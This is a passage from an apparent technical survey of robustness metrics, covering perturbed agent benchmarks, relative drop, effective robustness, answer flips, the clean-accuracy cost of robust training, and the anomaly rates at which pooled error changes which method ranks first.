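| Model | APEX-Agents: clean | Perturbed | Drop | Toolathlon: clean | Perturbed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 | 29.7 | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 15.8% | 32.0 | 28.3 | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 4.4% | 32.0 | 24.1 | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 | 21.4 | 23.6% |
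| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 | 23.0 | 28.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0 | 58.4 | 14.1% | 24.0 | 16.4 | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 | 54.1 | 15.5% | 16.0 | 8.3 | 48.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 | 36.4 | 43.1% | 12.0 | 7.1 | 40.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 | 52.3 | 27.4% | 16.0 | 7.1 | 55.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 | 33.3 | 40.5% | 24.0 | 18.7 | 22.1% |

Clean scores did not reliably predict performance on the altered tasks. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on clean APEX-Agents tasks, but Hunyuan fell to 54.1 and Qwen to 36.4. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest clean score, 88.0, but fell to 47.0. Anyone choosing by clean score would have picked it over DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which fell only from 84.0 to 80.3.

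The relative drop alone is no better as a guide. Kimi-K3 had the smallest drop on APEX-Agents, 2.5%, but its perturbed score was 39.0. GPT-5.6-Sol dropped 5.7%, but its perturbed score was 80.6, more than twice as high. GPT-5.6-Sol is therefore the better choice of the two for work with imperfect inputs.

Which benchmark the agents coped with better depends on the measure. Their average score fell by more points on APEX-Agents (15.3, against 6.6 on Toolathlon), but the relative drop was larger on Toolathlon (26.4%, against 21.8%). Xu and colleagues compare the benchmarks only by relative drop, because APEX-Agents gives partial credit and Toolathlon does not, so a point means something different on each.

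There are also two ways to average a relative drop. The 26.4% for Toolathlon is the drop in the average score, from 25.0 to 18.4. Averaging the ten models' own drops gives about 29.9%. Working from the average scores gives models with high clean scores more weight, since

$$\frac{\sum_m \left(C_m - P_m\right)}{\sum_m C_m} = \frac{\sum_m C_m D_m}{\sum_m C_m},$$

where $C_m$ and $P_m$ are model $m$'s clean and perturbed scores and $D_m$ is its relative drop. The three models with the lowest clean scores on Toolathlon also had the three largest drops, so giving every model equal weight raises the average. On APEX-Agents, the two methods give almost the same result, 21.8% and 21.6%.

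With only 25 clean tasks, a relative drop can also depend on very few successes. Qwen3.8-Max solved three of the clean Toolathlon tasks, for a score of 12.0, and its relative drop was 41%. With the same perturbed score, the drop would have been 11% if it had solved two clean tasks and 56% if it had solved four. Each model attempted each task only once, so luck could easily have produced a difference of one task. The 25 tasks also may not be typical, because they are the ones, out of 79, for which all the runs finished within the computing budget.

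Other findings do not show up in the overall gap. Among the five models with detailed results on both benchmarks, altered procedures lowered success most on APEX-Agents, while missing information in the user's request lowered it most on Toolathlon. For Hunyuan-3-High, a false description of a tool lowered success by 21.1 points, while adding a nonexistent tool lowered it by 4.3. A call to a nonexistent tool fails visibly, but a tool with a false description still runs, so the agent gets no warning. Under perturbation, Hunyuan also used an average of 73% more tokens (the units of text a model processes) per successful task, mostly because of a few very long runs.

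### When a small gap is misleading

A model with low clean accuracy has less accuracy to lose, so its gap can be smaller even when the anomaly affects it just as much. Suppose that blur makes 20% of photographs unrecognisable to any model and has no effect on the rest. A model with 90% clean accuracy will fall to about 72%, and one with 50% will fall to about 40%. The gaps are 18 and 10 points, although the blur affects both models equally. Dividing each gap by the model's clean score corrects this exactly, giving a relative drop of 20% for both. Xu and colleagues give the same reason for reporting relative drops.

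But the correction works only if the loss is proportional to the clean score, and often it isn't. In *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026) compared four small networks on seven sets of medical images. ABMIL had the highest retention under ordinary corruptions, 0.96, against 0.92 for ZACH-ViT. Yet ZACH-ViT ranked first by actual score on the corrupted images, with an average rank of 1.57, while ABMIL ranked third, with 3.14. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero point out that ABMIL had started from a lower clean score on most of the datasets.

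Effective robustness, which compares a model with a trend fitted to ordinary models, avoids assuming that losses are proportional.

A score may also have a floor well above zero. On a test with four answer options, random guessing gives 25%. Suppose a strong model falls from 85% to 30% and a weak one from 45% to 28%. The relative drops are 65% and 38%, so the weak model looks much more robust. In fact, the strong model has lost 55 of its 60 points above chance and the weak one 17 of its 20, which is 92% and 85%. Both are almost guessing. To allow for a floor $A_0$, a researcher can divide the gap by what the model could lose:

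$$\frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{anom}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_0}.$$

Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, apply this to models that answer questions about pictures. Their floor is the same model's accuracy without the picture, since a model can partly answer many questions from the text. A result of 100% means that the corruption has removed all the benefit of the picture.

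On MMMU-Pro, a set of hard questions with ten options each, Molmo2-4B and Molmo2-8B had nearly the same clean accuracy (31.8% and 31.2%), and each lost 5.6 points under its worst corruption. But pictures had added 12.0 points to the 4B model's accuracy and only 7.4 to the 8B model's, so the 4B model lost 47% of the benefit and the 8B model lost 76%. The correction does not always favour strong models. Qwen3-VL-30B started higher, at 40.7%, and lost 14.5 of the 17.0 points pictures had added, or 85%.

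A weakness of this measure is that its denominator can be small. For Qwen3-VL-4B, pictures added only 7.1 points on MMMU-Pro, and the average loss over all 133 corrupted settings was −6.8% of that benefit. This negative loss is a gain of about 0.5 points, or two to three questions out of 532, and is probably noise rather than a sign that corruption helps.

A single corruption that reduces every model to the same low accuracy can reverse an overall ranking based on retention, the share of clean accuracy a model keeps. Suppose a strong model has a clean accuracy of 80% and a weak one 60%. Under mild blur, the strong model retains 95% of its clean accuracy and the weak one 93%. Heavy noise reduces both to 10% accuracy, so the strong model retains 12.5% and the weak one 16.7%. Averaged over blur and noise, retention is 54% for the strong model and 55% for the weak one, so the weak model looks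 slightly more robust. When every model ends up at the same low score, the one that started highest has the largest drop, so the result mainly reflects clean accuracy.

Averaging over many anomalies can also hide a severe weakness. On MMBench, an easier set of picture questions, Saxena and colleagues' results imply that Qwen3-VL-4B loses only about 2 points on average from a clean accuracy of 88.4%, but its worst loss was 26.3 points. A user whose software resizes images in a harmful way would care far more about the worst loss than the average.

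A gap can shrink because clean performance got worse. Suppose ordinary training gives 90% accuracy on clean images and 70% on corrupted ones, while a method intended to be robust gives 75% and 65%. The second method halves the gap from 20 points to 10 and reduces the relative drop from 22% to 13%, even though it is less accurate on both kinds of image.

In the cash-machine study, extra training of TimesNet on persistent anomalies reduced the gap mostly by making forecasts of normal series worse. After this training, the MAE was 0.289 on anomalous series and 0.504 on normal ones, so the gap fell from 0.137 to −0.215, a change of 0.352. Better forecasts of anomalous series account for only 0.080 of that change, and worse forecasts of normal ones for the other 0.272. The negative gap means that the model now did better on anomalous series than on normal ones, which is undesirable for cash-machine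 operators.

### Flips in both directions

A gap is a net figure. Some cases that a model gets right when clean go wrong when anomalous, and usually a few change the other way. If $n_{\text{lost}}$ cases go from right to wrong and $n_{\text{gained}}$ from wrong to right, out of $n$ pairs, then

$$\text{gap} = \frac{n_{\text{lost}} - n_{\text{gained}}}{n}.$$

Out of 1,000 cases, one model might get 80 wrong on anomalous data that it got right on clean data, with no changes the other way. Another might get 200 newly wrong and 120 newly right. Both have a gap of 8 points, but the anomaly changed the result in 8% of cases for the first model and 32% for the second. This matters to anyone who relies on particular answers, such as a hospital that has checked a model on its common types of scan. With the second model, far more of those checks would no longer hold. Counting these changes requires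 a clean and an anomalous version of each case, which collections like VizWiz-Classification do not have.

In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) counted flips for 13 models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. Their test, Bench-C, has 849 questions, and they applied 19 corruptions at five severities to each question's image. The table shows the combined results for all models as shares of all clean and corrupted pairs.

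| | Right when corrupted | Wrong when corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| **Right when clean** | 39.91% | 12.04% |
| **Wrong when clean** | 4.82% | 43.23% |

Corruption turned a right answer wrong in 12.04% of pairs and a wrong answer right in 4.82%, so the gap is only about 7.2 points even though the result changed in almost 17% of pairs. The models lost 23% of the answers they had got right on clean images and corrected 10% of those they had got wrong.

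Models with similar gaps differed in how stable their answers were. Idefics3 lost 9.4 points and DeepSeek-VL2-Small lost 8.9, but corruption changed 29% of Idefics3's answers and 20% of DeepSeek's. Emu3 and Falcon2 each lost about 4 points, but corruption changed 20% of Emu3's answers and 26% of Falcon2's. These percentages include changes from one wrong answer to another, which don't affect accuracy.

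The gains are not necessarily a good sign. If a corruption destroys an image so thoroughly that the model has to guess among four options, it will still correctly answer about a quarter of the questions it previously got wrong. Sui and colleagues also checked how well the models' confidence matched whether their answers were right. As corruption became stronger, the match got worse on questions the models had originally answered correctly and better on those they had got wrong. They interpret the improvement as instability rather than real recovery. Even when an answer stayed right, the models were on average slightly less certain of it.

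The percentages do not carry over to ordinary use. Sui and colleagues started with 4,000 questions and favoured those on which corruption changed the answers of three small models, so flips are probably more common in Bench-C than elsewhere. The results also show again that the model with the smallest gap may not be the most accurate on corrupted images. Qwen2.5-VL had the largest loss of the 13 models, 11.5 points, and the lowest retention. It also had the highest accuracy on corrupted images, 55.2%, because it started at 66.7% on clean ones. Falcon2 had the smallest loss but reached only 40.1% on corrupted images.

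A flip can also occur without any anomaly. Language-model agents usually generate text partly at random, so an agent may solve a task once and fail it on the next attempt. AgentPerturb gave each model one attempt at each version of a task, so some of its flips must have happened by chance. Running the clean tasks twice would show how many chance flips to expect, and only flips beyond that number would count as an effect of the perturbation. An image classifier that always gives the same output for the same picture does not have this problem.

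Researchers can also count how often a model's predictions change, without checking whether they are correct. Hendrycks and Dietterich did this with ImageNet-P, a companion to ImageNet-C made of short sequences in which a photograph changes slightly from frame to frame. When the scale changed, ResNet-18 changed its prediction between consecutive frames 15.6% of the time. But a model that always gives the same wrong answer would score perfectly, so this measure can only supplement the clean and anomalous scores.

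For forecasts, the equivalent of a flip is a series whose error rises or falls when the anomaly is added. If an anomaly raises the error by 3 units on half the series and lowers it by 1 on the other half, the gap is 1 unit, the same as if it had raised every error by 1. The share of series that got worse and the size of their error increases distinguish the two situations.

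## Which baselines make the comparison fair

The gap compares the same model's scores with and without an anomaly. It doesn't show whether a robust method improved on ordinary training, or how much accuracy the method lost on clean data. Answering either question requires a separate baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the answer.

*ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the paths of moving objects, compares a predictor's score under a shift with two references. Comparing it with a naive baseline shows how good the predictions are, and comparing it with the same predictor's score in a setting without the shift shows how robust the predictor is.

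### Effective robustness

Models that do better on clean data usually do better on shifted data too, even if nobody designed them to be robust. Suppose a new method raises a classifier's clean accuracy from 76% to 80% and its accuracy on a shifted test set from 61% to 67%. An ordinary model with 80% clean accuracy might also reach 67% under the shift. If so, the method has improved accuracy in general but added no robustness.

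Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, test for this by fitting a trend to ordinary models. Let $\beta(x)$ be the anomalous score that the trend predicts for an ordinary model with clean score $x$. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is

$$\rho(f) = A_{\text{anom}}(f) - \beta\big(A_{\text{clean}}(f)\big).$$

A model on the trend has an effective robustness of zero, and a model above it is more accurate under shift than its clean accuracy predicts.

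A straight line through the raw percentages tends to fit badly near the ends of the scale. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and going from 98% to 99% halves the errors while going from 50% to 51% barely changes them. Taori and colleagues therefore convert both accuracies with the logit function before fitting the line:

$$\text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}, \qquad \text{logit}\,\beta(x) = w\,\text{logit}(x) + b.$$

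The fraction $x/(1-x)$ is the odds of a correct answer, and $w$ and $b$ come from a linear regression over the ordinary models.

Suppose the regression gives $w = 1$ and $b = -\ln 2$, which means that the shift halves the odds. An ordinary model with 80% clean accuracy has odds of 4 to 1. These fall to 2 to 1, so the trend predicts 66.7%. For a model with 90%, the odds fall from 9 to 1 to 4.5 to 1, and the prediction is 81.8%. Taori and colleagues give an example of two models, one that falls from 80% to 75% and one that falls from 90% to 76%. On this made-up trend, their effective robustness would be

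$$75 - 66.7 = +8.3 \text{ points} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 76 - 81.8 = -5.8 \text{ points}.$$

The model with 90% clean accuracy is still slightly better on the shifted data, but it does worse there than an ordinary model with the same clean accuracy.

The example also shows why the gap and the retention can mislead. If a model follows the trend exactly, increasing its clean accuracy from 80% to 90% shrinks its gap from 13.3 to 8.2 points and raises its retention from 83% to 91%, but its effective robustness stays at zero.

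Some researchers use the probit function instead of the logit. It replaces an accuracy with the value below which that share of a standard normal distribution lies, so 80% becomes 0.84. The two usually give similar trends. A probit line that matches the example's logit line at clean accuracies of 50% and 90% predicts 67.3% at 80%, compared with 66.7% for the logit line. Many published values of effective robustness are no larger than this 0.6-point difference.

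### What the trend showed for ImageNet models

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models. They fitted the trend between clean and shifted accuracy to 78 models trained on the standard training set without any robustness method. Another 86 used such a method, and most of the rest were trained on much more data. One shifted test set, ImageNetV2, reproduces the original ImageNet test set with new photographs. Clean accuracy predicted accuracy on it almost perfectly, with an $r^2$ of 1.00.

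Most robustness methods added little or nothing beyond the trend. In the appendix to *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a clean accuracy of 76.1% and averaged 41.6% on synthetic corruptions. Training with DeepAugment and AugMix, which alter the training images, raised the average on corruptions to 58.3% at almost the same clean accuracy (75.8%). But effective robustness on ImageNetV2 rose only from −0.77 to −0.08 points, from just below the trend to roughly on it.

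The main exception was training on more data, though the gains were small and inconsistent. EfficientNet-L2, trained on 300 million images, lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, compared with the 8.6 predicted by the trend for a model with its clean accuracy. A ResNet-101 trained on the same images was 0.23 points below the trend.

Effective robustness also allows a stricter test of whether robustness to synthetic anomalies predicts robustness to natural ones. Agnihotri and colleagues found a correlation of 0.759 for street scenes, but they used raw scores, which depend partly on general ability. Taori and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between effective robustness on synthetic corruptions and on ImageNetV2. The two figures are not directly comparable because the tasks and models differ. Random error also probably weakens the second correlation, since most effective robustness values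 on ImageNetV2 are close to zero. Even so, several models were well above the trend on synthetic corruptions but on or near it on ImageNetV2.

A method can raise effective robustness while making a model worse on both test sets. For this reason, Taori and colleagues also measure relative robustness, which compares a model $f'$ that uses the method with its undefended counterpart $f$, the same model without it:

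$$\tau(f') = A_{\text{anom}}(f') - A_{\text{anom}}(f).$$

Adversarial training, in which a model learns from images that an attack has altered, shows why both measures are needed. ImageNet-Vid-Robust scores a model on its worst prediction for a group of neighbouring video frames. Adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points above the trend on this test. But their average relative robustness, which Taori and colleagues calculated for ResNet-50 models, was −8.5 points. The ordinary models were more accurate even on the worst frames because their clean accuracy was much higher.

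### When the trend is a poor reference

The trend is a fair baseline only if the clean test set is equally familiar to all the models. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of captioned images. The YFCC models appeared more robust on ImageNetV2 when the clean test set was ImageNet, but the ImageNet models appeared more robust when the clean test set was drawn from YFCC. In both cases, the models trained on the other dataset had low clean scores, so the trend predicted low scores under shift and their actual scores looked high by comparison.

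Shi and colleagues correct for this by using two clean test sets, one for each source of training data. If a model scores $x$ on one and $y$ on the other, the prediction becomes

$$\text{logit}\,\beta(x, y) = w_x\,\text{logit}(x) + w_y\,\text{logit}(y) + b.$$

They applied the correction to models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned images. Averaged over four shifted test sets, these models' effective robustness fell from 5.96 points to 0.00. Adding a second predictor never worsens a least-squares fit on the models used to fit it, so results for other models are stronger evidence. Downloaded models trained on LAION were not used in the fit, and their average fell from 22.6 points to 1.3. On ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of objects, 7.5 of the original 39.8 points remained.

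This method needs a test set that matches each model's training data, so it can't be used for models whose developers keep that data private. It is also useful only for explaining a result. Someone who needs a classifier for sketches can choose the one with the highest accuracy on sketches, whether that accuracy comes from robustness or the training data.

For some shifts, no trend fits well enough to serve as a baseline. In *Models Out Of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) pruned CIFAR-10 classifiers, removing some of each network's weights, and fitted a separate probit line for each of three architectures. With one type of pruning, clean accuracy explained an average of 96% of the variation in accuracy under changes in brightness, but only 16% under Gaussian noise. A model's distance from a line that fits so badly is weak evidence of its robustness. The trend can even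 reverse on some subsets of the data.

Comparing only the best model of each kind can hide whether an advantage goes beyond the trend between clean accuracy and accuracy under shift. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) compares the usual discriminative classifiers, which learn to tell classes apart, with generative ones, which learn what the images in each class look like. The generative classifiers did better under shift on all five benchmarks. On some, they also had higher clean accuracy and were on the same trend line as the discriminative ones. On others, they were above the line with equal or lower clean accuracy, and only those results are evidence of effective robustness.

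*CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests image classifiers under gradually increasing shifts, likewise attributes part of larger models' greater robustness to their higher clean accuracy. In one exception, ConvNeXt was less robust than DeiT3, another image model, despite having higher clean accuracy.

A model that scores higher than its clean accuracy predicts on one shifted test set may not do so on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. During training, they repeatedly tested the models on one clean set and seven shifted ones. They subtracted the accuracy predicted from the clean score from the actual accuracy on each shifted set, then correlated the remainders across sets. The same two sets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another.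 Accuracy also differed greatly between sets. The largest OPT model averaged 86.0% on one and 49.7% on another, where guessing gives 50%. These correlations are across stages of training, with at most 128 training examples, so they may not apply to comparisons between finished models.

### What robustness costs on clean data

The clean cost of a robust method is the clean accuracy it gives up:

$$\text{clean cost} = A_{\text{clean}}(\text{undefended}) - A_{\text{clean}}(\text{robust}).$$

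If a paper reports only that a robust classifier has 84% clean accuracy, readers can't tell how much accuracy the robust training sacrificed, because the same classifier might have reached 86% or 94% with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) estimated the clean accuracy that 186 adversarially trained models would have reached with ordinary training. The models came from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models against a standard set of attacks.

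The table shows how many points of clean accuracy robust models lose on average, compared with different choices of ordinary models. "Same or related architecture" uses an ordinary model with the same network design or, if Bunzel found no published accuracy for that design, a similar one. In the tests marked $\ell_\infty$, the attack can change every colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255 for CIFAR and 4 for ImageNet. The $\ell_2$ test limits the total size of the change instead.

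| Test | Robust models | Best ordinary model | Median ordinary model | Same or related architecture | Same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 98 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 20 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | 38 | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | 30 | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The average accuracy loss ranges from 7.7 to 29.5 points against the best ordinary model and from 3.5 to 17.5 points against an ordinary model with a matched architecture. The first comparison measures how much accuracy a user gives up by choosing a robust model over the most accurate one available. The second comes closer to measuring the loss due to adversarial training itself.

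The choice of baseline can make a large difference for a single model. The most robust ImageNet model on the leaderboard has 78.8% accuracy on clean data and 62.1% under attack. Its clean accuracy is 12.2 points below that of the best ordinary model (91.0%), but only 3.8 points below the ordinary median (82.6%). The best ordinary model, CoCa, is a foundation model for images and text, while 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet models used no extra training data, so some of the 12.2-point gap probably reflects data and architecture. The median depends on which models are on the list, and the ordinary ImageNet models include systems that learn from one or a few examples, with accuracy as low as 38.1%.

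Architecture matching is the most relevant comparison for judging a method, but 94 of the 184 matches, all for CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, use a related architecture instead of the same one. For example, WideResNet-40-8 stands in for WideResNet-70-16, a much larger network. The larger network would probably be more accurate with ordinary training, so this substitution may understate how much accuracy is lost through robust training. In the $\ell_2$ test, one robust WideResNet-70-16 even appears to beat ordinary training by 0.17 points.

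On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the substitutions seem to have the opposite effect because of a mistake. Bunzel reports that the most robust model, with 75.13% clean accuracy, is 20.21 points below its stand-in. The stand-in must then have scored 95.34%, exactly the figure given for WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10. WideResNet-28-10, another ordinary network of the same family, reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the gap 5.6 points. The average gap of 17.5 points for CIFAR-100 is therefore probably too high. The figure of 14.0 points for exact matches avoids this problem but covers only 10 of the 38 models.

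Even models with the same architecture may have been trained differently. Bunzel took the accuracies of the ordinary models from published papers and model collections, and about a quarter of the robust models in the two CIFAR $\ell_\infty$ tests had used extra data. If their ordinary counterparts had not, the calculated loss of accuracy from robust training is too small. The fairest comparison is to train the same architecture twice, on the same data and with the same settings, and use the robust method only the first time. Bunzel recommends such retraining as future work.

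### Robustness as insurance

Weighing worse results on clean data against better results on bad data is a much older idea than neural networks. In *Rejection of Outliers*, Anscombe (1960) considered rules for discarding suspicious measurements, such as one of three chemical readings that is far from the other two. Earlier statisticians had treated such rules as significance tests and focused on how often they reject a reading. Anscombe argued that "a rejection rule is like a householder's fire insurance policy", and that anyone choosing a rule should ask what the premium is, how much protection the policy gives, and how likely a fire is.

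In Anscombe's definition, the premium is the percentage by which the rule increases the variance of the estimate when all the readings are good. The protection is the reduction in variance, or in mean squared error, when some readings are bad. Guttman and Smith (1969), in *Investigation of Rules for Dealing With Outliers in Small Samples*, wrote both as fractions. For a true value $\mu$, the ordinary mean $\bar{y}$ and a robust estimate $\hat{\mu}$, they are

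$$\text{premium} = \frac{V(\hat{\mu}) - V(\bar{y})}{V(\bar{y})}, \qquad \text{protection} = \frac{E(\bar{y}-\mu)^2 - E(\hat{\mu}-\mu)^2}{E(\bar{y}-\mu)^2},$$

where $V$ is the variance and $E$ the expected value. The premium applies to good data and the protection to data with a bad reading.

Suppose a laboratory takes three readings with normally distributed errors of standard deviation $\sigma$, and uses their median instead of their mean. With good readings, the variance is $0.449\sigma^2$ for the median and $0.333\sigma^2$ for the mean, so the premium, the increase in variance from using the median, is 35%. If a fault adds $6\sigma$ to one reading, the mean squared error is about $\sigma^2$ for the median and $4.33\sigma^2$ for the mean, so the protection, the reduction in error from using the median, is 77%. As in Anscombe's comparison with fire insurance, the choice then depends on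 how likely a fault is. The median has the lower expected squared error if more than about 3% of the sets of three contain a fault of this size.

The premium corresponds to the clean cost, expressed as a share of the undefended method's error. In the CIFAR-10 $\ell_\infty$ test, a clean cost of 7.6 points raises the average clean error from about 5% to 12.5%, a premium of roughly 150%. The protection corresponds to what Taori and colleagues call relative robustness, since both compare the robust method with its undefended counterpart on anomalous data. Anscombe's anomalies are in the data used to calculate the estimate, whereas the attacks in RobustBench alter test images. Anscombe ignored the cost of computation, but pointed out that the premium would otherwise have to include it.

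Statisticians still use this framework. *Robust heavy-tailed versions of generalized linear models with applications in actuarial science* (2023) plots each method's protection against its premium. One robust method dominates another if it has a smaller premium and greater protection. If it is better on only one, the choice depends on how common the anomalies are and how much each kind of error matters.

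*A Simple Robust Procedure in Instrumental Variables Regression* (2026) measures the precision a robust method loses on clean data by its relative efficiency, which is the ordinary method's variance divided by the robust method's. The median of three readings has a relative efficiency of 74%. The paper's own procedure also falls below 100% on clean data, because it sometimes wrongly flags good observations as outliers.

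### Names with more than one meaning

Researchers define both "effective robustness" and "relative robustness" in more than one way, so readers have to check the formula before comparing figures from different papers.

| Name | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Effective robustness | Taori and colleagues | Anomalous score minus the trend's prediction |
| Effective robustness | Ponnock | Anomalous score divided by clean score |
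| Relative robustness | Taori and colleagues | Anomalous score minus the undefended counterpart's |
| Relative robustness | Pathak and colleagues | Anomalous score divided by clean score |

The ratio that appears twice in the table is the retention. Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, notes that it conflicts with the earlier definition of effective robustness and reports results under both definitions. Ponnock trained image classifiers to copy how a pretrained model distributes its attention over an image. Across 15 runs, the ratio rose with training length (correlation 0.978). Effective robustness, measured as distance from a fitted trend, fell with longer training. One possible reason is that longer training also raises clean accuracy, and the ratio tends to rise with clean accuracy even for a model that stays on the trend.

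*Robust Onion* (Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues, 2026), a study of object detectors, uses "relative robustness" for the ratio of the anomalous score to the clean score. The detector FIBER-B scored 49.5 on clean images and 30.8 on pixelated ones, a ratio of 0.62. After further training on a different task, it scored 15.5 and 10.9, a ratio of 0.70. The extra training made the detector more robust by this definition, but its score on pixelated images fell by 19.9 points, so its relative robustness is −19.9 points by the definition of Taori and colleagues, with the original detector as the counterpart.

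## Why a single error figure can name the wrong winner

A robust method often does slightly worse than ordinary training on clean data and much better on anomalous data. The pooled error, which averages over all test cases, depends on the proportion that are anomalous. Changing that proportion can reverse the ranking of two methods, even though the methods themselves haven't changed.

### Pooled error and the tie point

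Let $p$ be the share of anomalous cases, and let $E_{\text{clean}}$ and $E_{\text{anom}}$ be a method's average errors on clean and anomalous cases. The pooled error is

$$E(p) = (1-p)\,E_{\text{clean}} + p\,E_{\text{anom}} = E_{\text{clean}} + p\,(E_{\text{anom}} - E_{\text{clean}}).$$

The difference in brackets is the gap. The pooled error is linear in $p$, with the clean error as its intercept and the gap as its slope.

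A reader can calculate the pooled error for any anomaly rate from the clean and anomalous errors, but can't recover those two errors from the pooled one. A pooled error of 30 at an anomaly rate of 10% could come from a method with an error of 30 on both kinds of case, or from one with 28 on clean cases and 48 on anomalous ones.

Suppose methods A and B have clean errors $C_A$ and $C_B$ and gaps $G_A$ and $G_B$. Their lines cross at the anomaly rate

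$$p^* = \frac{C_B - C_A}{G_A - G_B}.$$

If A is better on clean cases and B is better on anomalous ones, $p^*$ lies between 0 and 1, and A has the lower pooled error below it and B above it. If one method is better on both, it wins at every anomaly rate. The tie point is easier to remember as odds:

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{\text{what B loses on clean cases}}{\text{what B gains on anomalous cases}}.$$

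The two methods tie when the odds of a case being anomalous equal B's extra error on clean cases divided by its reduction in error on anomalous ones. In Anscombe's insurance terms, the extra error is the premium and the reduction is the protection. If B's error is 2 units higher on clean cases and 8 units lower on anomalous ones, the odds are 1 to 4, so the methods tie when 20% of the cases are anomalous.

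The anomaly rate of a test set usually comes from its design and has little to do with the rate in real use. A set with one anomalous copy of each clean case has a rate of 50%. Pooling the clean photographs with all 75 corrupted versions of each in ImageNet-C would give almost 99%.

The formula works for any measure that averages over cases, such as accuracy, MAE or MSE. It doesn't work for the root mean squared error (RMSE), because the squared errors have to be averaged before taking the root:

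$$\text{RMSE}(p) = \sqrt{(1-p)\,\text{RMSE}_{\text{clean}}^2 + p\,\text{RMSE}_{\text{anom}}^2}.$$

Suppose method A has an RMSE of 10 on clean cases and 50 on anomalous ones, and method B has 14 and 30. At an anomaly rate of 10%, a simple weighted average gives 14.0 for A and 15.6 for B, so A seems better. The correct pooled RMSE is 18.4 for A and 16.3 for B, so B is better. The two methods tie at an anomaly rate of 5.7%, but the weighted average would put the tie at 16.7%.

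The straight line also holds only if a method's errors on each kind of case stay the same when the anomaly rate changes. A model that keeps adapting during use may learn from the anomalies it encounters, so its errors have to be measured separately at each rate.

### Three winners among four forecasting methods

Ekstrand, Mattsson and colleagues (2025), in *Weighted Contrastive Learning for Anomaly-Aware Time-Series Forecasting*, provide a real example. The paper comes from the same group as the Co-TSFA study and also concerns cash machines. It uses two years of daily withdrawals from about 1,300 locations and compares four ways of training TimesNet to forecast them:

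- ordinary training on normal series;
- fine-tuning, which adapts the model to series with injected anomalies;
- plain contrastive learning, which adds a penalty when the model's internal representations of a normal series and its anomalous copy are far apart;
- WECA, the paper's own method, which weakens that penalty as the anomaly becomes more severe.

Without the weakening, a model might represent a severe surge and a normal series identically, and then it couldn't forecast them differently.

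The error measure is the symmetric mean absolute percentage error. In its usual form, it divides each forecast's absolute error by the average size of the forecast and the actual value, then averages the results over all forecasts, so the linear formula applies. In the table, the clean and anomalous errors are published figures, and the pooled errors are calculated from them with the formula. Bold marks the lowest error in each column.

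| Training | Clean error | Anomalous error | Gap | Pooled, $p$ = 5% | Pooled, $p$ = 50% | Pooled, $p$ = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.73 | 37.91 | 9.18 | 29.19 | 33.32 | 36.99 |
| Fine-tuned on anomalies | 31.50 | **30.69** | **−0.81** | 31.46 | 31.10 | **30.77** |
| Plain contrastive | **28.62** | 33.09 | 4.47 | **28.84** | 30.86 | 32.64 |
| WECA | 28.70 | 31.78 | 3.08 | 28.85 | **30.24** | 31.47 |

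Three of the four methods win at some anomaly rate. Plain contrastive learning and WECA tie at

$$p^* = \frac{28.70 - 28.62}{4.47 - 3.08} \approx 0.06,$$

and WECA and fine-tuning tie at

$$p^* = \frac{31.50 - 28.70}{3.08 + 0.81} \approx 0.72.$$

Plain contrastive learning has the lowest pooled error when anomalous series make up less than about 6% of the test set, WECA has the lowest between 6% and 72%, and fine-tuning has the lowest above that. WECA would therefore have the lowest pooled error on a paired test set with one anomalous copy of each series, and fine-tuning would have the lowest on a set with twelve altered copies of each, the ratio in AgentPerturb.

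These tie points are uncertain because they depend on differences smaller than the spread between training runs. WECA's clean error is 0.08 points higher than that of plain contrastive learning, and its anomalous error is 1.09 points higher than that of fine-tuning. If WECA's clean error had been 28.90 instead of 28.70, the lower tie point would have been 18% instead of 6%. At 28.60, WECA would have beaten plain contrastive learning at every anomaly rate.

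Fine-tuning has by far the smallest gap but the highest clean error, so it has a lower pooled error than ordinary training only when more than 28% of the series are anomalous. In the earlier Co-TSFA study, which measured MAE, TimesNet with extra training on persistent anomalies had a lower pooled error than TimesNet with Co-TSFA only when the anomaly rate was above about 80%.

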